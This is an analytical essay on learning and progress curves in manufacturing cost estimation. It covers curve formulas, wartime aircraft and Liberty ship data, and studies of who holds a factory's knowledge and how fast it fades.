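US defence analysts now use Crawford's unit curve more often than Wright's cumulative average curve. Ahern and colleagues call the unit curve the more common technique for estimating the recurring costs of aircraft, and they use it, plotting each lot's average cost at the lot's midpoint. Official teaching and guidance cover both curves. Smith's *Cost Improvement Analysis*, a course text for the Air Force Institute of Technology, introduces them together. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a page of the agency's cost guide, associates the average form with Wright.

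In GAO's example of a 90 percent curve, the average cost per unit is 100 dollars for the first 10 units, 90 for the first 20 and 81 for the first 40. A buyer who has already paid for the first 10 should expect to pay an average of 80 dollars each for the next 10, not 90, because all 20 cost 1,800 dollars and the first 10 cost 1,000, which leaves 800 for the second batch.

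## The progress curve as a measure of a whole factory's improvement

Wright recognised that a factory's labour hours can fall for reasons other than workers getting quicker. After the Second World War, many who studied these curves objected to calling them learning curves. Several also doubted that a straight line on logarithmic axes could describe such a mixture of causes.

### Why many authors avoided the word "learning"

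Colasuonno preferred "progress curve" because "learning" implies that the workers do the learning. They clearly contribute, but nobody knew how many of the hours saved to credit to them, since better management, engineering changes and simpler methods also saved time.

In 1959, after studying IBM's factory at Endicott, New York, R. W. Conway and Andrew Schultz concluded that an operator's practice at a fixed task contributed negligibly to most manufacturing progress. Changes in tools, methods and product design mattered far more, and these usually came from managers and engineers. According to dos Reis's 1977 dissertation, *Manufacturing Progress Functions*, Conway and Schultz examined one accounting machine in detail and checked the results on other IBM machines.

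In one of Conway and Schultz's cases, a conveyor set the pace of the work. Once its speed had settled, the operators could not work any faster, yet hours per unit continued to fall. Redesigns eliminated some operations, and better quality reduced rework. This was only one company, and Conway and Schultz traced causes through factory records rather than by experiment, but the case does show that hours per unit can fall without operators working faster.

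Other authors had related reasons. Billon wanted a name broad enough to cover every influence on manufacturing time, and chose "time reduction curve". Robinson (1979), in *Technological Shift*, a paper on how new technologies replace old ones, used "progress function" to avoid the human overtones of "learning". No name ever won general acceptance, even within the aircraft industry:

| Name | Some of its users |
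|---|---|
| Learning curve | US Air Force and several of its contractors |
| Progress curve | McDonnell Aircraft |
| Improvement curve | Boeing |
| Time reduction curve | Douglas Aircraft |
| Experience curve | Glenn L. Martin Company, and Boeing in an earlier pamphlet |
| Manufacturing progress function | Conway and Schultz |
| Start-up curve | Nicholas Baloff, for machine-based industries |

The Air Force's 1959 pricing guide used "learning curve", while researchers who worked for the Air Force often wrote "progress curve". Both terms are still used in defence costing. Ahern and colleagues write about "learning curves", but their data come from a Pentagon form called the progress curve report. Boeing and Martin used "experience curve" for labour hours well before the Boston Consulting Group gave that name to a claim about total cost.

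### Curves that start slowly or level off

G. W. Carr of McDonnell Aircraft argued in 1946 that a factory's curve should look like a stretched S on logarithmic axes, falling gently at first, then steeply, and finally leveling off. Carr assumed that every crew improves along an 80 percent curve, but that the factory hires its crews one after another as production speeds up. A new crew is therefore building its first airplane when the original crew is already on its tenth or fifteenth.

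Suppose one crew builds four airplanes, taking 100 hours for the first and 64 for the fourth. A second crew then joins, and each crew builds one more. The experienced crew takes 60 hours and the new crew 100, an average of 80. If the first crew had built both airplanes, the average would have been 58. The factory's hours per airplane have risen from 64 to 80, although both crews are improving as expected.

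Carr attributed the steep middle section to better tooling and to dividing the airplane into sub-assemblies that workers could reach more easily. Eventually the hours approach a limit that only a redesign or new tools can lower. In parts production, machine speed sets that limit early on. Billon objected that Carr offered no data for the S-shaped curve, and found that post-war airframe hours fitted a straight line well. However, French wartime data did show the slow start.

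The S-curve still matters to estimators because it changes what they can infer from a short record. Johnstone (2024), in *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves*, warns that an analyst who extends the slope from a development programme may miss the steeper fall in early production and overestimate costs. An analyst who extends the slope from early production may underestimate them, because the curve may flatten as the design and the factory mature.

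The French data came from P. Guibert, whose book of 1945 made the rate of production part of the curve. Smith (1976), in *An Investigation of Changes in Direct Labor Requirements*, gives a formula that can be written as

y = M + K / (x − P)

Here y is the hours for airframe x divided by the hours for a hypothetical reference airframe. Guibert fitted the constants M, K and P separately for output of 10, 20, 50 and 100 airframes a month. The fraction shrinks as x grows, so y approaches a floor at M. Thurstone's typing formula has the same shape when rewritten to give time instead of speed.

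With Guibert's constants, a given airframe takes more hours to build at a higher monthly production rate, the reverse of an economy of scale. Guibert had noticed that the number of airframes finished before the factory reached its peak rate was about equal to the number then under construction. A plausible explanation for the extra hours is that a fast-growing factory starts many airframes before it has finished enough to learn what to change.

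After the war the Air Force paid the Stanford Research Institute to study how quickly aircraft production could expand. The institute's formula, usually called Stanford-B, gives a new product credit for experience with earlier ones:

C(x) = a · (x + B)^(−b)

B is the experience the factory already has when production begins, measured in equivalent units. It is usually between 1 and 10, and 4 is a typical value. If B is 4, the factory builds its first unit as if it were the fifth. The constant a is then what the first unit would have cost without the earlier experience, rather than its actual cost.

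J. R. de Jong, who studied skilled work, instead added a part that practice cannot reduce, such as the time a machine needs to make a cut. If M now stands for that part's share of the first unit's time, the formula is

C(x) = C1 · [M + (1 − M) · x^(−b)]

The table compares both formulas with the plain power law. All three columns use an 80 percent slope and a constant of 100 hours.

| Unit | Plain power law | Stanford-B, with B = 4 | De Jong, with M = 0.25 |
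|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 59.6 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 56.2 | 85 |
| 4 | 64 | 51.2 | 73 |
| 16 | 41.0 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 33.1 |

The Stanford-B curve is much flatter than the power law at the start, but the two are nearly the same by the thousandth unit. Under Stanford-B, the first doubling of cumulative output reduces the hours per unit to 94 percent of their previous level. De Jong's curve flattens as output grows, so the first doubling reduces the hours to 85 percent, but the tenth reduces them only to 94 percent. Replacing x with (x + B) in De Jong's formula gives an S-curve, which falls slowly at first and later levels off towards a floor.

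The extra constants make these formulas more realistic but harder to use. Colasuonno quotes one writer who reported that the Stanford institute had stopped using its own formula because B was so difficult to estimate. Another said the formula described few data sets better than a straight line did.

M causes a similar problem. Moore (2015), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Curve Models in Defense Airframe Cost Estimating*, tested Stanford-B, De Jong's formula and an S-curve against the conventional curve on the costs of the F-15 fighter. Moore took M to be the automated share of production, which official statistics described as very low without giving a figure. De Jong's formula and the S-curve seemed more accurate if M was below 0.1, and the conventional curve was more accurate from 0.1 upwards, so without a figure for M the result was inconclusive. De Jong's formula becomes the plain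 power law when M is zero, so it did best where it differed least from that law. Johnson had also tested De Jong's formula and the S-curve in an earlier thesis on the flattening at the end of the curve, and that result was inconclusive too.

In 1966 Nicholas Baloff proposed a sharper break between a start-up phase and a steady state in machine-based production, which many people thought had no progress curve. During start-up, output per unit of time follows a rising power law, a · x^b. After that, it fluctuates around a constant level. Colasuonno reports that 20 of Baloff's 28 cases had two clearly separate phases. In the other eight, productivity was still rising when the records ended.

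Baloff thought that longer records would have shown a plateau in those eight cases too. He may be right, but this argument makes the theory hard to refute, since any record without a plateau can be called too short. The formula also doesn't give the date or height of the plateau, which a planner most needs to know.

Colasuonno suggested an economic reason why progress might stop. Improving a machine process takes engineers' time, and each further doubling of output takes longer than the one before. The return on their work therefore falls, until managers move them to a newer problem. On this account, a plateau could be the point at which the firm stopped trying to improve the process, rather than a physical limit.

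### Why different slopes cannot add up to a straight line

Werner Hirsch published evidence in 1952 that the slope depends on the kind of work. In the records of a large machine-tool builder, hours followed an average curve of about 87 percent for machining and 75 percent for assembly. Assembly involves more hand work, so people have more room to improve it, whereas the machine's speed fixes much of the time spent on machining.

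This has an awkward consequence, which Asher set out for RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, in 1956. Like Wright's total of labour and material costs, a total of labour hours cannot follow a straight line if its parts follow straight lines with different slopes. Suppose a product needs 50 hours of assembly on a 75 percent curve and 50 hours of machining on a 90 percent curve:

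| Unit | Assembly hours | Machining hours | Total hours | Share of the total left by the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 2 | 37.5 | 45 | 82.5 | 82.5% |
| 16 | 15.8 | 32.8 | 48.6 | 84.5% |
| 128 | 6.7 | 23.9 | 30.6 | 86.2% |
| 1,024 | 2.8 | 17.4 | 20.2 | 87.6% |
| 2,048 | 2.1 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 87.9% |

At each doubling, the combined ratio is the average of 75 and 90 percent, weighted by the hours that each kind of work takes at that point. If s is assembly's current share of the hours, the ratio is

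0.75 · s + 0.90 · (1 − s)

At the start, assembly's share of total hours, s, is one half, so the first doubling of output reduces hours per unit to 82.5 percent of their previous level. Assembly hours fall faster than machining hours, so s shrinks to about 14 percent by unit 1,024, and the next doubling, the eleventh, reduces hours per unit only to about 88 percent. The ratio keeps rising toward 90 percent without reaching it, although both components are still improving at their original rates.

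The same reasoning applies one level down. If machining is itself a sum of jobs with different slopes, it cannot follow a straight line either. Conway and Schultz concluded that, strictly speaking, the straight line can hold at only one level, whether that is the operation, the department or the whole product.

Asher tested the argument on airframe makers' records for separate departments. Dos Reis reports that sheet-metal work, machining and materials processing had slopes between 76 and 87 percent, while major and final assembly had slopes between 69 and 75 percent. The sum of the departments' curves began to level off at about unit 125. Extending a straight line from unit 100 to unit 1,000 would have produced an error of about 25 percent, but extending one from unit 600 to unit 1,000 would have produced little error. Material costs bent the total cost curve further, falling so slowly that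 their share of production cost rose from 10 percent at the first unit to almost 40 percent at the thousandth.

Colasuonno objected that real data points scatter, so a straight line may fit the totals quite well even when the departments have different slopes. This is a fair objection for short runs. In the example above, the ratio changes by only two percentage points over the first four doublings, and ordinary factory disruptions could easily hide that. But a line that fits a short run well can be wrong when extended. One drawn through units 1 and 16 would give 16.5 hours for unit 1,024, almost a fifth too low.

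For the same reason, a high correlation is weak evidence that a curve is straight. Billon fitted straight lines to the hours for 54 products from three manufacturers, and the index of correlation exceeded 0.90 for 50 of them. A straight line fitted to the bent curve in the table would have a correlation above 0.99.

Billon's data are more useful for judging whether the curve existed only because managers planned for it. Workers may slow down to match an easy schedule, and managers may revise one that proves too hard, so a factory that schedules hours along a straight line could end up with actual hours that follow that line. Billon's three firms did not plan with such curves, yet most of their products showed a regular decline.

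Asher suggested that so many wartime curves looked straight because the aircraft industry was changing from small batches to mass production, and new methods repeatedly lowered the minimum that labor hours were approaching. A series of separate improvements could then look like one steady decline.

### How well the curves predicted labour hours

The shape of the curve matters less to a buyer than the size of the error in the estimate. Alchian (1963) measured that error in *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*. He began the work in 1948 at RAND, where he needed cost estimates for competing weapon systems. After seeing wartime production data, he called it a "potentially embarrassing error" to relate cost to the rate of output and ignore the quantity produced. He finished the paper by 1949, but it relied on classified data and was not made public until 1963.

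Alchian used data from an Air Force compilation on the wartime makers of military aircraft. The data were in direct labour hours per pound of airframe, which makes large and small airplanes easier to compare. He fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes to 22 cases. He saw no sign that the hours had stopped falling, but cautioned that they might at much larger outputs. The slopes and starting levels differed between airplanes, even those of the same type.

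These differences undermined the "80 percent curve" as a general rule. In 1947, Crawford and a colleague named Strauss calculated an average of almost exactly 80 percent across 118 wartime models. But a buyer pays for one particular airplane, whose hours may be far from the average.

Alchian then used the curves to predict the labour needed for the first 1,000 airplanes of a model. With an average curve for the industry, or for a type such as bombers, the weighted average error was about 25 percent. Using a curve fitted to the manufacturer's own past performance reduced the error surprisingly little, to about 22 percent, which is 2.2 million hours on a programme that takes ten million.

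Forecasts are more accurate once production has begun. For 28 products, Billon estimated the slope from the first few lots, usually three, and missed the final slope by an average of 1.3 percent. The resulting estimates of labour hours were within 7 percent of the actual figure in about 72 percent of cases, though a few were wrong by 20 percent or more. Billon and Alchian studied different products, so the forecast errors they found are not strictly comparable. Still, Billon concluded that the curve was of limited use before production and much more useful after a number of units had been built.

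The slope is hard to guess in advance partly because researchers disagree about what makes it steep. At IBM, hours fell faster for machines that were unlike earlier ones. Hirsch found the opposite. When a manufacturer followed a lathe with a greatly improved model, hours fell faster for the new lathe than for the old one. Experience could plausibly leave a factory with fewer easy savings to make once production starts, or help it find savings quickly.

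Preparation also changes the slope, which makes the progress ratio a poor measure of efficiency. According to a Boeing study that Colasuonno describes, thorough planning and tooling reduce the hours for the first unit and leave less to improve later. Suppose an unprepared factory starts at 100 hours on an 80 percent curve, and a well-prepared one starts at 60 hours on a 90 percent curve. The sixteenth unit takes them 41 and 39 hours respectively. The prepared factory has needed fewer hours for each of the sixteen units, but anyone who compared only the slopes would think it had performed worse.

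Asher found that in the records of 12 post-war fighters, a higher figure for the first unit went with a steeper slope. Baloff later found similar patterns in steel and glass, and hoped to predict a new product's slope from its starting level. Some of the pattern may be an artefact, because the first-unit figure is usually an extrapolation, and any error that makes the fitted line too steep also makes that figure too high.

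IBM worked backwards to avoid guessing the first unit's hours. Its engineers estimated how long the work would take once the tools were complete and the operators fully trained. They then judged when production would reach that level, typically after 12 months for parts and 18 to 24 months for final assembly. From that point they drew the line back towards the first unit, using a slope from similar machines. The method still depended on judgement, but engineers can often estimate a mature process more easily than a first attempt.

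### Adding the rate of production

All these curves except Guibert's omit the rate of production, although a higher rate can lower or raise the cost of a unit. Asher expected the net effect to be small within the usual range of rates, because when a set-up already serves many parts, a higher rate saves little more.

Contract negotiations over the F-4 fighter in the 1970s show how hard it is to estimate the effect of a higher production rate on assembly hours. The Air Force wanted to raise production from 15 airplanes a month to 18. The manufacturer replied that each airplane would need more assembly hours, because new and recalled workers would be less efficient. It estimated the extra hours from what happened in 1967, when production rose from 43 airplanes a month to 67. But the earlier increase to 15 a month had added fewer hours than this method predicted, and the estimate for the new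 increase came down by about three quarters.

Statistical studies from the same period also disagreed. A 1974 RAND report, reviewed by Smith, compared 29 aircraft programmes and concluded that nobody could predict the effect of production rate with confidence. An analysis of the F-4 and the A-7 attack airplane that same year found a large effect. Most of the programmes in RAND's sample were small and slow, while the F-4 and A-7 programmes had produced airplanes by the thousand. RAND also used one average rate for each programme, which hides any change made partway through. Ahern and colleagues report that Smith's own tests found a statistically significant relationship between production rate and hours.

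In 2025, Ahern and colleagues tested for a rate effect using what they believe is the largest set of Air Force data yet collected for the purpose. They began with 158 programmes and kept the 68 aircraft programmes with suitable records, which covered 540 production lots. For each programme, they fitted the ordinary unit curve with and without a rate term like the one in GAO's guidance, then measured how far each fitted curve was from the actual average cost of each lot. The rate term reduced a programme's median error by 10 percent on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 19 percent. They conclude that a rate effect exists in Air Force aircraft and that the improvement is worth millions of dollars per airplane.

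The second conclusion goes too far. The 10 percent is a proportion of the error, not of the airplane's cost. In the five sample programmes with printed figures, the ordinary curve's median error was between 1.6 and 4 percent, so a 10 percent reduction would lower an error of 4 percent to 3.6 percent. The errors also measure how well each curve fits recorded costs, and an extra term nearly always improves such a fit, especially with only about eight lots per programme. A fairer test would fit both curves to the early lots and compare how well they predict the costs of the later ones.

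Ahern and colleagues recommend using the rate term only for the later part of a programme. In the 36 programmes with usable dates, the term typically became statistically significant about 20 percent after initial operational capability, when the first group of aircraft is ready for its mission. They interpret this as the stage when economies of scale begin to appear. The timing could also have a statistical cause, because the effects of rate and cumulative output are hard to separate while a factory is still speeding up.

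## Who or what learns when a factory improves

Each airplane a factory finishes adds one to its cumulative output and a little to the experience of everyone who worked on the airplane, including the riveters, the engineers who designed the parts and the firm that supplied the wiring. A curve fitted to cumulative output can't show which of them improved. To find out, researchers look for events that affect one possible holder of the knowledge but not the others, such as a large turnover of staff or the start of a new shift.

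| Possible holder of the knowledge | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Production workers | Hours rise when experienced workers leave |
| Engineers and managers | Hours stop falling when they move to another project, although production continues |
| Machines and tools | Hours fall after new equipment arrives, and a new crew does as well with it as the old one |
| Routines, such as schedules, written procedures and ways of moving parts | Hours keep falling despite staff turnover and without new equipment |
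| Suppliers | Bought-in parts get cheaper or fit better for every customer |
| Other firms | A late entrant starts with fewer hours per unit than the pioneers did |

Who or what learns also affects whose output an analyst should plot on the horizontal axis. If workers hold the knowledge, the analyst should count what the present workers have made. If the knowledge passes freely between firms, the whole industry's output is the better measure.

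### Autonomous and induced learning

In 1965 Ferdinand Levy distinguished autonomous learning, which comes from production experience, from induced learning, which comes from deliberate efforts to improve the process. Induced learning can come from planning before production starts or from the work of industrial engineers afterward. According to Lapré's *Inside the Learning Curve* (2011), Levy also found that earlier experience and training explained some of the differences in how fast individual workers learned.

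Dutton and Annie Thomas, who reviewed more than 200 studies in 1984, kept this distinction and added another, between causes inside the firm and causes outside it. That gives four combinations, for which examples might be:

| | Autonomous | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the firm | Riveters get faster because they have driven thousands of rivets | Engineers redesign a product so that it needs fewer operations |
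| Outside the firm | A supplier's parts fit better because the supplier has made more of them | A firm builds another company's airplane under licence and gets that company's help |

Real cases are harder to classify. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) mentions the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per worker hour rose by about 2 percent a year for 15 years without new investment. This looks like autonomous learning, but the lack of investment doesn't show that nobody was trying to improve the process, because engineers and managers can do that without buying anything.

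The distinction matters because, under the usual formula, managers can speed up learning only by producing more. Dutton and Thomas collected progress ratios from more than 100 studies and found that they ranged from 55 to 108 percent. (At 108 percent, costs rise as output accumulates.) If improvement simply followed from production, it would be hard to explain why some producers improved so much more than others.

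Deliberate effort does not always help. Lapré describes a 1991 study in which Paul Adler and Kim Clark included engineering work and training as variables in learning curve models of two production departments. In one department, engineering raised productivity and training disrupted it, while in the other the effects were reversed. The effect of engineering may have depended on its purpose, since changes that make a product easier to build should save time, but changes that make it perform better can disrupt the work.

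Lapré and colleagues later found a similar split at a factory making tyre cord. Improvement projects reduced waste faster when they produced both an explanation of the problem and a solution that worked on the factory floor. Projects that produced only an explanation slowed the reduction. Many of these projects came from the company's central research staff, whose ideas were not yet ready for full-scale production.

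Hatch and Mowery (1998) found that in semiconductor manufacturing, cumulative engineering work rather than cumulative volume raised the share of usable chips while a process was new. Once the process matured, both contributed. An analyst with only production figures would probably have credited all of the improvement to volume, because engineering work and output both accumulate over time.

### The B-17 plant and its changing workforce

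Mishina's study of the Boeing plant in Seattle is a good test of whether workers hold the knowledge, because so many of them left. The first five airplanes of the main production version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours each. The figure fell to a low of 15,316 hours in August 1944.

An ordinary learning curve fitted to the plant's monthly figures shows hours falling by 27.9 percent per doubling of cumulative output. The fit looks good, but its errors follow a pattern, especially in 1944, which suggests the equation leaves something out. Mishina went through the plant's history to see what that might be.

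Economies of scale did not explain the fall in hours. Boeing had put 69 percent of its wartime investment in place by the end of 1941 and 96 percent by the end of 1942, and it later built almost five times as many airplanes as the 75 a month for which it had designed the plant and tools. Larger batches did not explain the fall either, because batch size changed in jumps while the hours declined smoothly.

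Boeing had little earlier experience. It built 6,981 B-17s, but in the quarter-century before the war it had built only about 2,100 airplanes, most of them smaller than the B-17 and not made of metal. Douglas and Vega learned from Boeing's plant when they began building the bomber too. The airplane also became harder to assemble because engineers added guns and armour. They made 1,549 changes to the three production versions, mostly in response to requests from the battlefield.

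Between August 1941 and February 1942, the number of workers at Boeing's plant rose from 9,972 to 21,083, before settling at around 17,000. Many of the original craftsmen enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing had to lower its hiring standards. The plant employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944. Most of these women had worked in a factory for only a year or two when the plant reached its lowest hours per airplane.

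Mishina concludes that the workers were not the main holders of the learning. This is convincing for the original staff's craft knowledge, which the plant evidently managed without, but less so for skill gained through ordinary practice. The sewing-machine operators in Taylor's study needed at most 27 weeks to master their jobs, so a riveter with a year's experience may already have been close to full speed. High turnover does rule out a workforce whose average skill kept rising for three years.

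Mishina's own explanation is that the plant learned to move airplanes through the building faster. In a steady state, the number of unfinished airplanes is

work in progress = throughput time × monthly output

where throughput time is how long an airplane spends in the plant, in months. The average fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.88 in 1943 and 0.48 in 1944. At the peak rate of 362 airplanes a month, a throughput time of 0.48 months means about 174 unfinished airplanes in the building. At the 1942 speed there would have been about 536, and the plant had no room for them.

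Managers shortened the time needed to build each airplane partly by dividing it into more sub-assemblies, which let more people work at once without getting in each other's way. They also introduced templates and illustrated instructions, so that fewer parts came out the wrong size. Assembly took about 80 percent of the direct hours, and workers spent much of that time reworking parts that did not fit. On this account, the time fell mainly because workers spent less of it waiting, carrying things and correcting mistakes.

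All this needed more office staff. Production planning and control grew from 200 people in 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, although the later figure includes some who worked on the B-29. Direct labour hours exclude these people, so the curve somewhat overstates the saving. At their peak there were about a sixth as many planners as production workers, so the correction is small compared with the 89 percent fall.

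Ross Thomson, who commented on the study, accepted Mishina's explanation for the period after mid-1942, when labour productivity grew by about 4 percent a month. He credited much of the earlier growth, which was 14 percent a month, to new equipment, economies of scale and probably methods learned from other firms. Who or what held the plant's knowledge may therefore have changed over time.

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, shows how much a factory's improvement depends on the way the firm sets up production. Ford built its knowledge into permanent steel dies, heavy fixtures and moving conveyors. The plant took a very long time to start because its engineers had to settle every technical detail first, and the war ended before it reached full capacity. Once running, it was highly efficient. Mishina regards its early improvement as adjustment to a fixed design, after which little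 further progress would have followed.

### The highest output so far as a measure of experience

If a plant learns by finding ways to produce faster, then the hundredth month at the same speed should teach it very little. Mishina therefore proposed replacing cumulative output with the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far, and called the process "learning by stretching". His preferred equation has the form

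H = A · k^(−0.735) · X^(−0.266) · Z^(−0.524)

H is hours per airplane, A is a constant, k is capital per hour of labour, X is the current month's output and Z is the highest monthly output to date. With the other terms held constant, doubling Z reduces hours per airplane by 30 percent, and doubling X reduces them by 17 percent. When Mishina added cumulative output to an equation that already included Z, its estimated effect was close to zero.

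The equation can account for most of the rise in hours at the end of 1944. Output fell from about 260 airplanes in August to 100 in December, while the record stayed at 362. If capital per hour is ignored, the equation predicts that the lower rate would raise hours from 15,316 to about 19,700. Hours actually rose to 21,357, and disruption from converting the plant to the B-29 could explain some of the difference.

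But the test rests on only the nine months after production peaked. While production was expanding, current output and record output had a correlation of 0.996, too high to tell them apart. Almost any measure of experience that stopped growing in March 1944 would have done better than cumulative output, which kept growing.

Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart. With a workforce of about 17,000, the plant could raise its monthly output only by using fewer hours per airplane or by working longer hours. Mishina uses new production records to explain the improvement, but they were partly a result of it. He makes the same argument against economies of scale, saying that high output may have resulted from efficiency rather than caused it.

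The tyre-cord study offers some support, since the highest output to date explained that factory's learning curve better than cumulative output or elapsed time did. When Lapré, a co-author of that study, reviewed the field in 2011, these were the only two studies that had compared all three measures.

### Capital and quality in the Liberty shipyards

Economists long regarded the American Liberty ships of the Second World War as the clearest evidence for learning by doing. Sixteen shipyards built 2,580 of these cargo ships to one standard design. In 1945 Searle calculated that labour hours per ship fell by between 12 and 24 percent with each doubling of a yard's cumulative output. Twenty years later, Leonard Rapping pooled data from 15 yards and controlled for labour and the number of building berths. A doubling of cumulative output was still associated with 11 to 34 percent more production,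 while the passage of time made no significant difference.

Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, checked the assumptions behind this result against government records, especially those of the Calship yard in Los Angeles. Rapping had no figures for capital and had used the number of berths instead. But Calship's initial funding for berths and their supporting facilities was only about a third of what the government eventually authorised. Much of the rest paid for bigger cranes, welding equipment and buildings for prefabricating large sections of ship. In January 1942, for example, the yard got $2.8 million for such improvements, after it had begun 19 ships.

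Capital and cumulative output therefore rose together, so in an equation that omits capital, its effects would appear as effects of cumulative output. Differences between yards also suggest that capital affected productivity. The four yards with above-average productivity had about 41 tons of crane capacity per berth, compared with 27 tons in three less productive yards.

Managers may have learned from experience which equipment to ask for. Thompson answers that the large investments followed new government contracts, such as the order for 109 more ships in January 1942. The contracts explain when the money arrived, but not why the yard spent it on cranes and prefabrication instead of more berths. Experience may have guided that choice, in which case some of the learning went into the equipment.

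The ships also varied in quality. More than a tenth developed fractures, which Thompson attributes to poor supervision and to hurried welding by workers on incentive pay. Ships built in fewer hours were more likely to crack, so some of the apparent progress came from worse work.

The starting point was also misleading. Calship began its first ship in May 1941, while much of the yard was still under construction, and spent 1.7 million labour hours on it. Thompson estimates that low productivity on roughly the first dozen ships may explain half of the growth in productivity during the war. A curve that starts with those ships therefore partly measures the completion of the shipyard.

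After allowing for capital, quality and the use of capacity, Thompson concluded that learning by doing explained almost none of the improvement at Calship. The data do not fully support this conclusion, because authorised capital and cumulative output both only ever rose. Rapping's estimate of learning could therefore include the effect of capital, and Thompson's estimate of the effect of capital could include learning. The records do show that shipbuilding at Calship was not a "clean experiment", and that estimates like Rapping's overstate learning.

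### Defects in a car plant

Levitt and colleagues followed about 190,000 cars through an American-style assembly line during one production year. The equipment stayed essentially the same throughout, so changes in capital did not complicate the analysis. The carmaker had just redesigned the car and reorganised the plant around teams, so nearly everything was new. The researchers counted defects instead of labour hours, because line speed depended partly on demand and holidays.

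Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks, and to about 10 by the end of the year. In the daily data, defects fell by about 19 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. Independent inspections of finished cars showed a similar improvement, so the decline was not merely a result of workers reporting fewer problems.

Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had spent one week watching the first shift. The second shift had fewer defects than the first from the start, and its defect rate stayed about 5 to 10 percent lower on average over the year. If only the first shift's workers had held the knowledge, the second shift should have started again at a high defect rate.

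Researchers had used a new shift as a test before Levitt and colleagues did. *Organizational Learning Curves* (Epple, Argote and Devadas, 1991) used a learning-curve model to study how knowledge moves within a plant. Both shifts use the same equipment, so knowledge built into it should be available to the second shift at once. *An empirical investigation of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer* (Epple, Argote and Murphy, 1996) applied this idea to a plant that introduced a second shift. Levitt and colleagues report that this study also found considerable transfer.

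Unlike new workers, new models brought many defects when the car plant introduced a second version of the car and later a third. The third version also raised defects on the first by almost 30 percent while its production was starting up, perhaps because it took up the time of people who would otherwise have been fixing problems on the first. So the knowledge was specific to the product but not to the people making it.

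The researchers also studied absences and found that reducing them to the level of the plant's better weeks would have lowered defects by only about 1 percent. They read this as further evidence that individual workers held little of the knowledge. But the plant's teams rotated through their tasks and covered for one another, so a missing worker's colleagues probably knew the job. The result therefore shows only that no single worker was indispensable.

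Their comparison of defects across shifts needs the same caution. Workstations with many defects on one shift tended to have many on the other, even though different people worked each shift. About two-thirds of the stations in the worst fifth on the first shift were also in the worst fifth on the second. This shows that some jobs are hard for everybody, but it is weak evidence about where the solutions are kept.

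The most plausible mechanism in the study is that workers reported problems and managers fixed them. Each team wrote its problems on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came round and dealt with those they could fix at a reasonable cost. For instance, a worker might notice that a bolt was hard to reach, and a manager might have the tool changed. The next person at the station would then benefit without knowing there had been a problem. In Levy's terms, the worker's discovery is autonomous and the manager's repair is induced, and the improvement needs both.

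An analyst fitting a learning curve should therefore count the whole line's output, because the second shift benefited from cars it had not built. Combining the output of different versions, however, would overstate the experience available for a new version.

### How long experience lasts

A curve based on cumulative output assumes that an airplane built ten years ago counts for as much as one built last week. To relax this, researchers let old experience fade:

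E(t) = λ · E(t−1) + q(t)

E(t) is the stock of experience at the end of month t, q(t) is that month's output, and λ is the share of the old stock that remains from one month to the next. If λ is 1, no experience is lost and E is cumulative output.

In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) applied this idea to the Liberty shipyards and found that knowledge faded rapidly. According to Mishina, their estimate implies that only 3.2 percent of a yard's stock of knowledge would survive a year, equivalent to losing a quarter every month. The table applies this rate to a yard that delivers 10 ships a month for two years and then 5 a month.

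| Time | Ships that month | Cumulative output | Experience if a quarter fades each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Month 3 | 10 | 30 | 23 |
| Month 12 | 10 | 120 | 39 |
| Month 24 | 10 | 240 | 40 |
| Month 30 | 5 | 270 | 24 |

After the first year the yard gains almost nothing from further production, because each month's new experience only replaces what has been lost. When output halves, experience shrinks, and on an 80 percent curve hours per ship would rise by about 19 percent between months 24 and 30. A curve based on cumulative output would predict a fall of nearly 4 percent over the same period.

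With such fast forgetting, experience soon settles at four times the monthly output. It then becomes another measure of the rate of production, so an analyst can no longer easily distinguish forgetting from lost economies of scale. At each of the four largest shipyards, the last Liberty ship took more hours than the yard's best, from 13 percent more at Bethlehem-Fairfield to 80 percent more at Oregon. A yard's last ship will usually take more hours than its best, but 80 percent is a large gap.

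It's also unclear who forgot. Worker turnover, the obvious explanation, had little to do with the estimated loss. Mishina objected that a theory of forgetting should specify who knew what in the first place and why they lost it so quickly. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson re-estimated the rate for the shipyards and found much less forgetting than Argote and her colleagues had. The fast rate therefore looks doubtful even for the shipyards from which it was estimated.

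The evidence from the car plant is also weak. Levitt and colleagues estimated that the plant lost 3 to 7 percent of its experience each week, but allowing for this hardly improved the fit of their curve, and a simple time trend fit about as well.

The evidence for forgetting is stronger for airliners, whose makers often slow production for years at a time. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found that one manufacturer's costs did not fit the rule that unit cost falls as cumulative production grows. A model in which experience fades fitted them much better. Only some of the experience carried over from one generation of the aircraft to the next. The relevant measure of such a producer's experience would be its recent output plus a reduced amount for earlier models. A gap in orders would then raise the cost of the next airplane, and a buyer who extended the old curve across the gap would expect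 too low a price.

### Whether experience travels between firms

Ownership seems to affect how far knowledge spreads. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple studied a year and a half of weekly records from 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania. The stores all belonged to the same chain, but 10 different franchisees owned them. The cost per pizza fell as stores gained experience, and stores benefited from the experience of others with the same owner but not from that of other franchisees' stores. A store's experience is therefore better measured by the combined output of its owner's stores than by its own output or the whole chain's.

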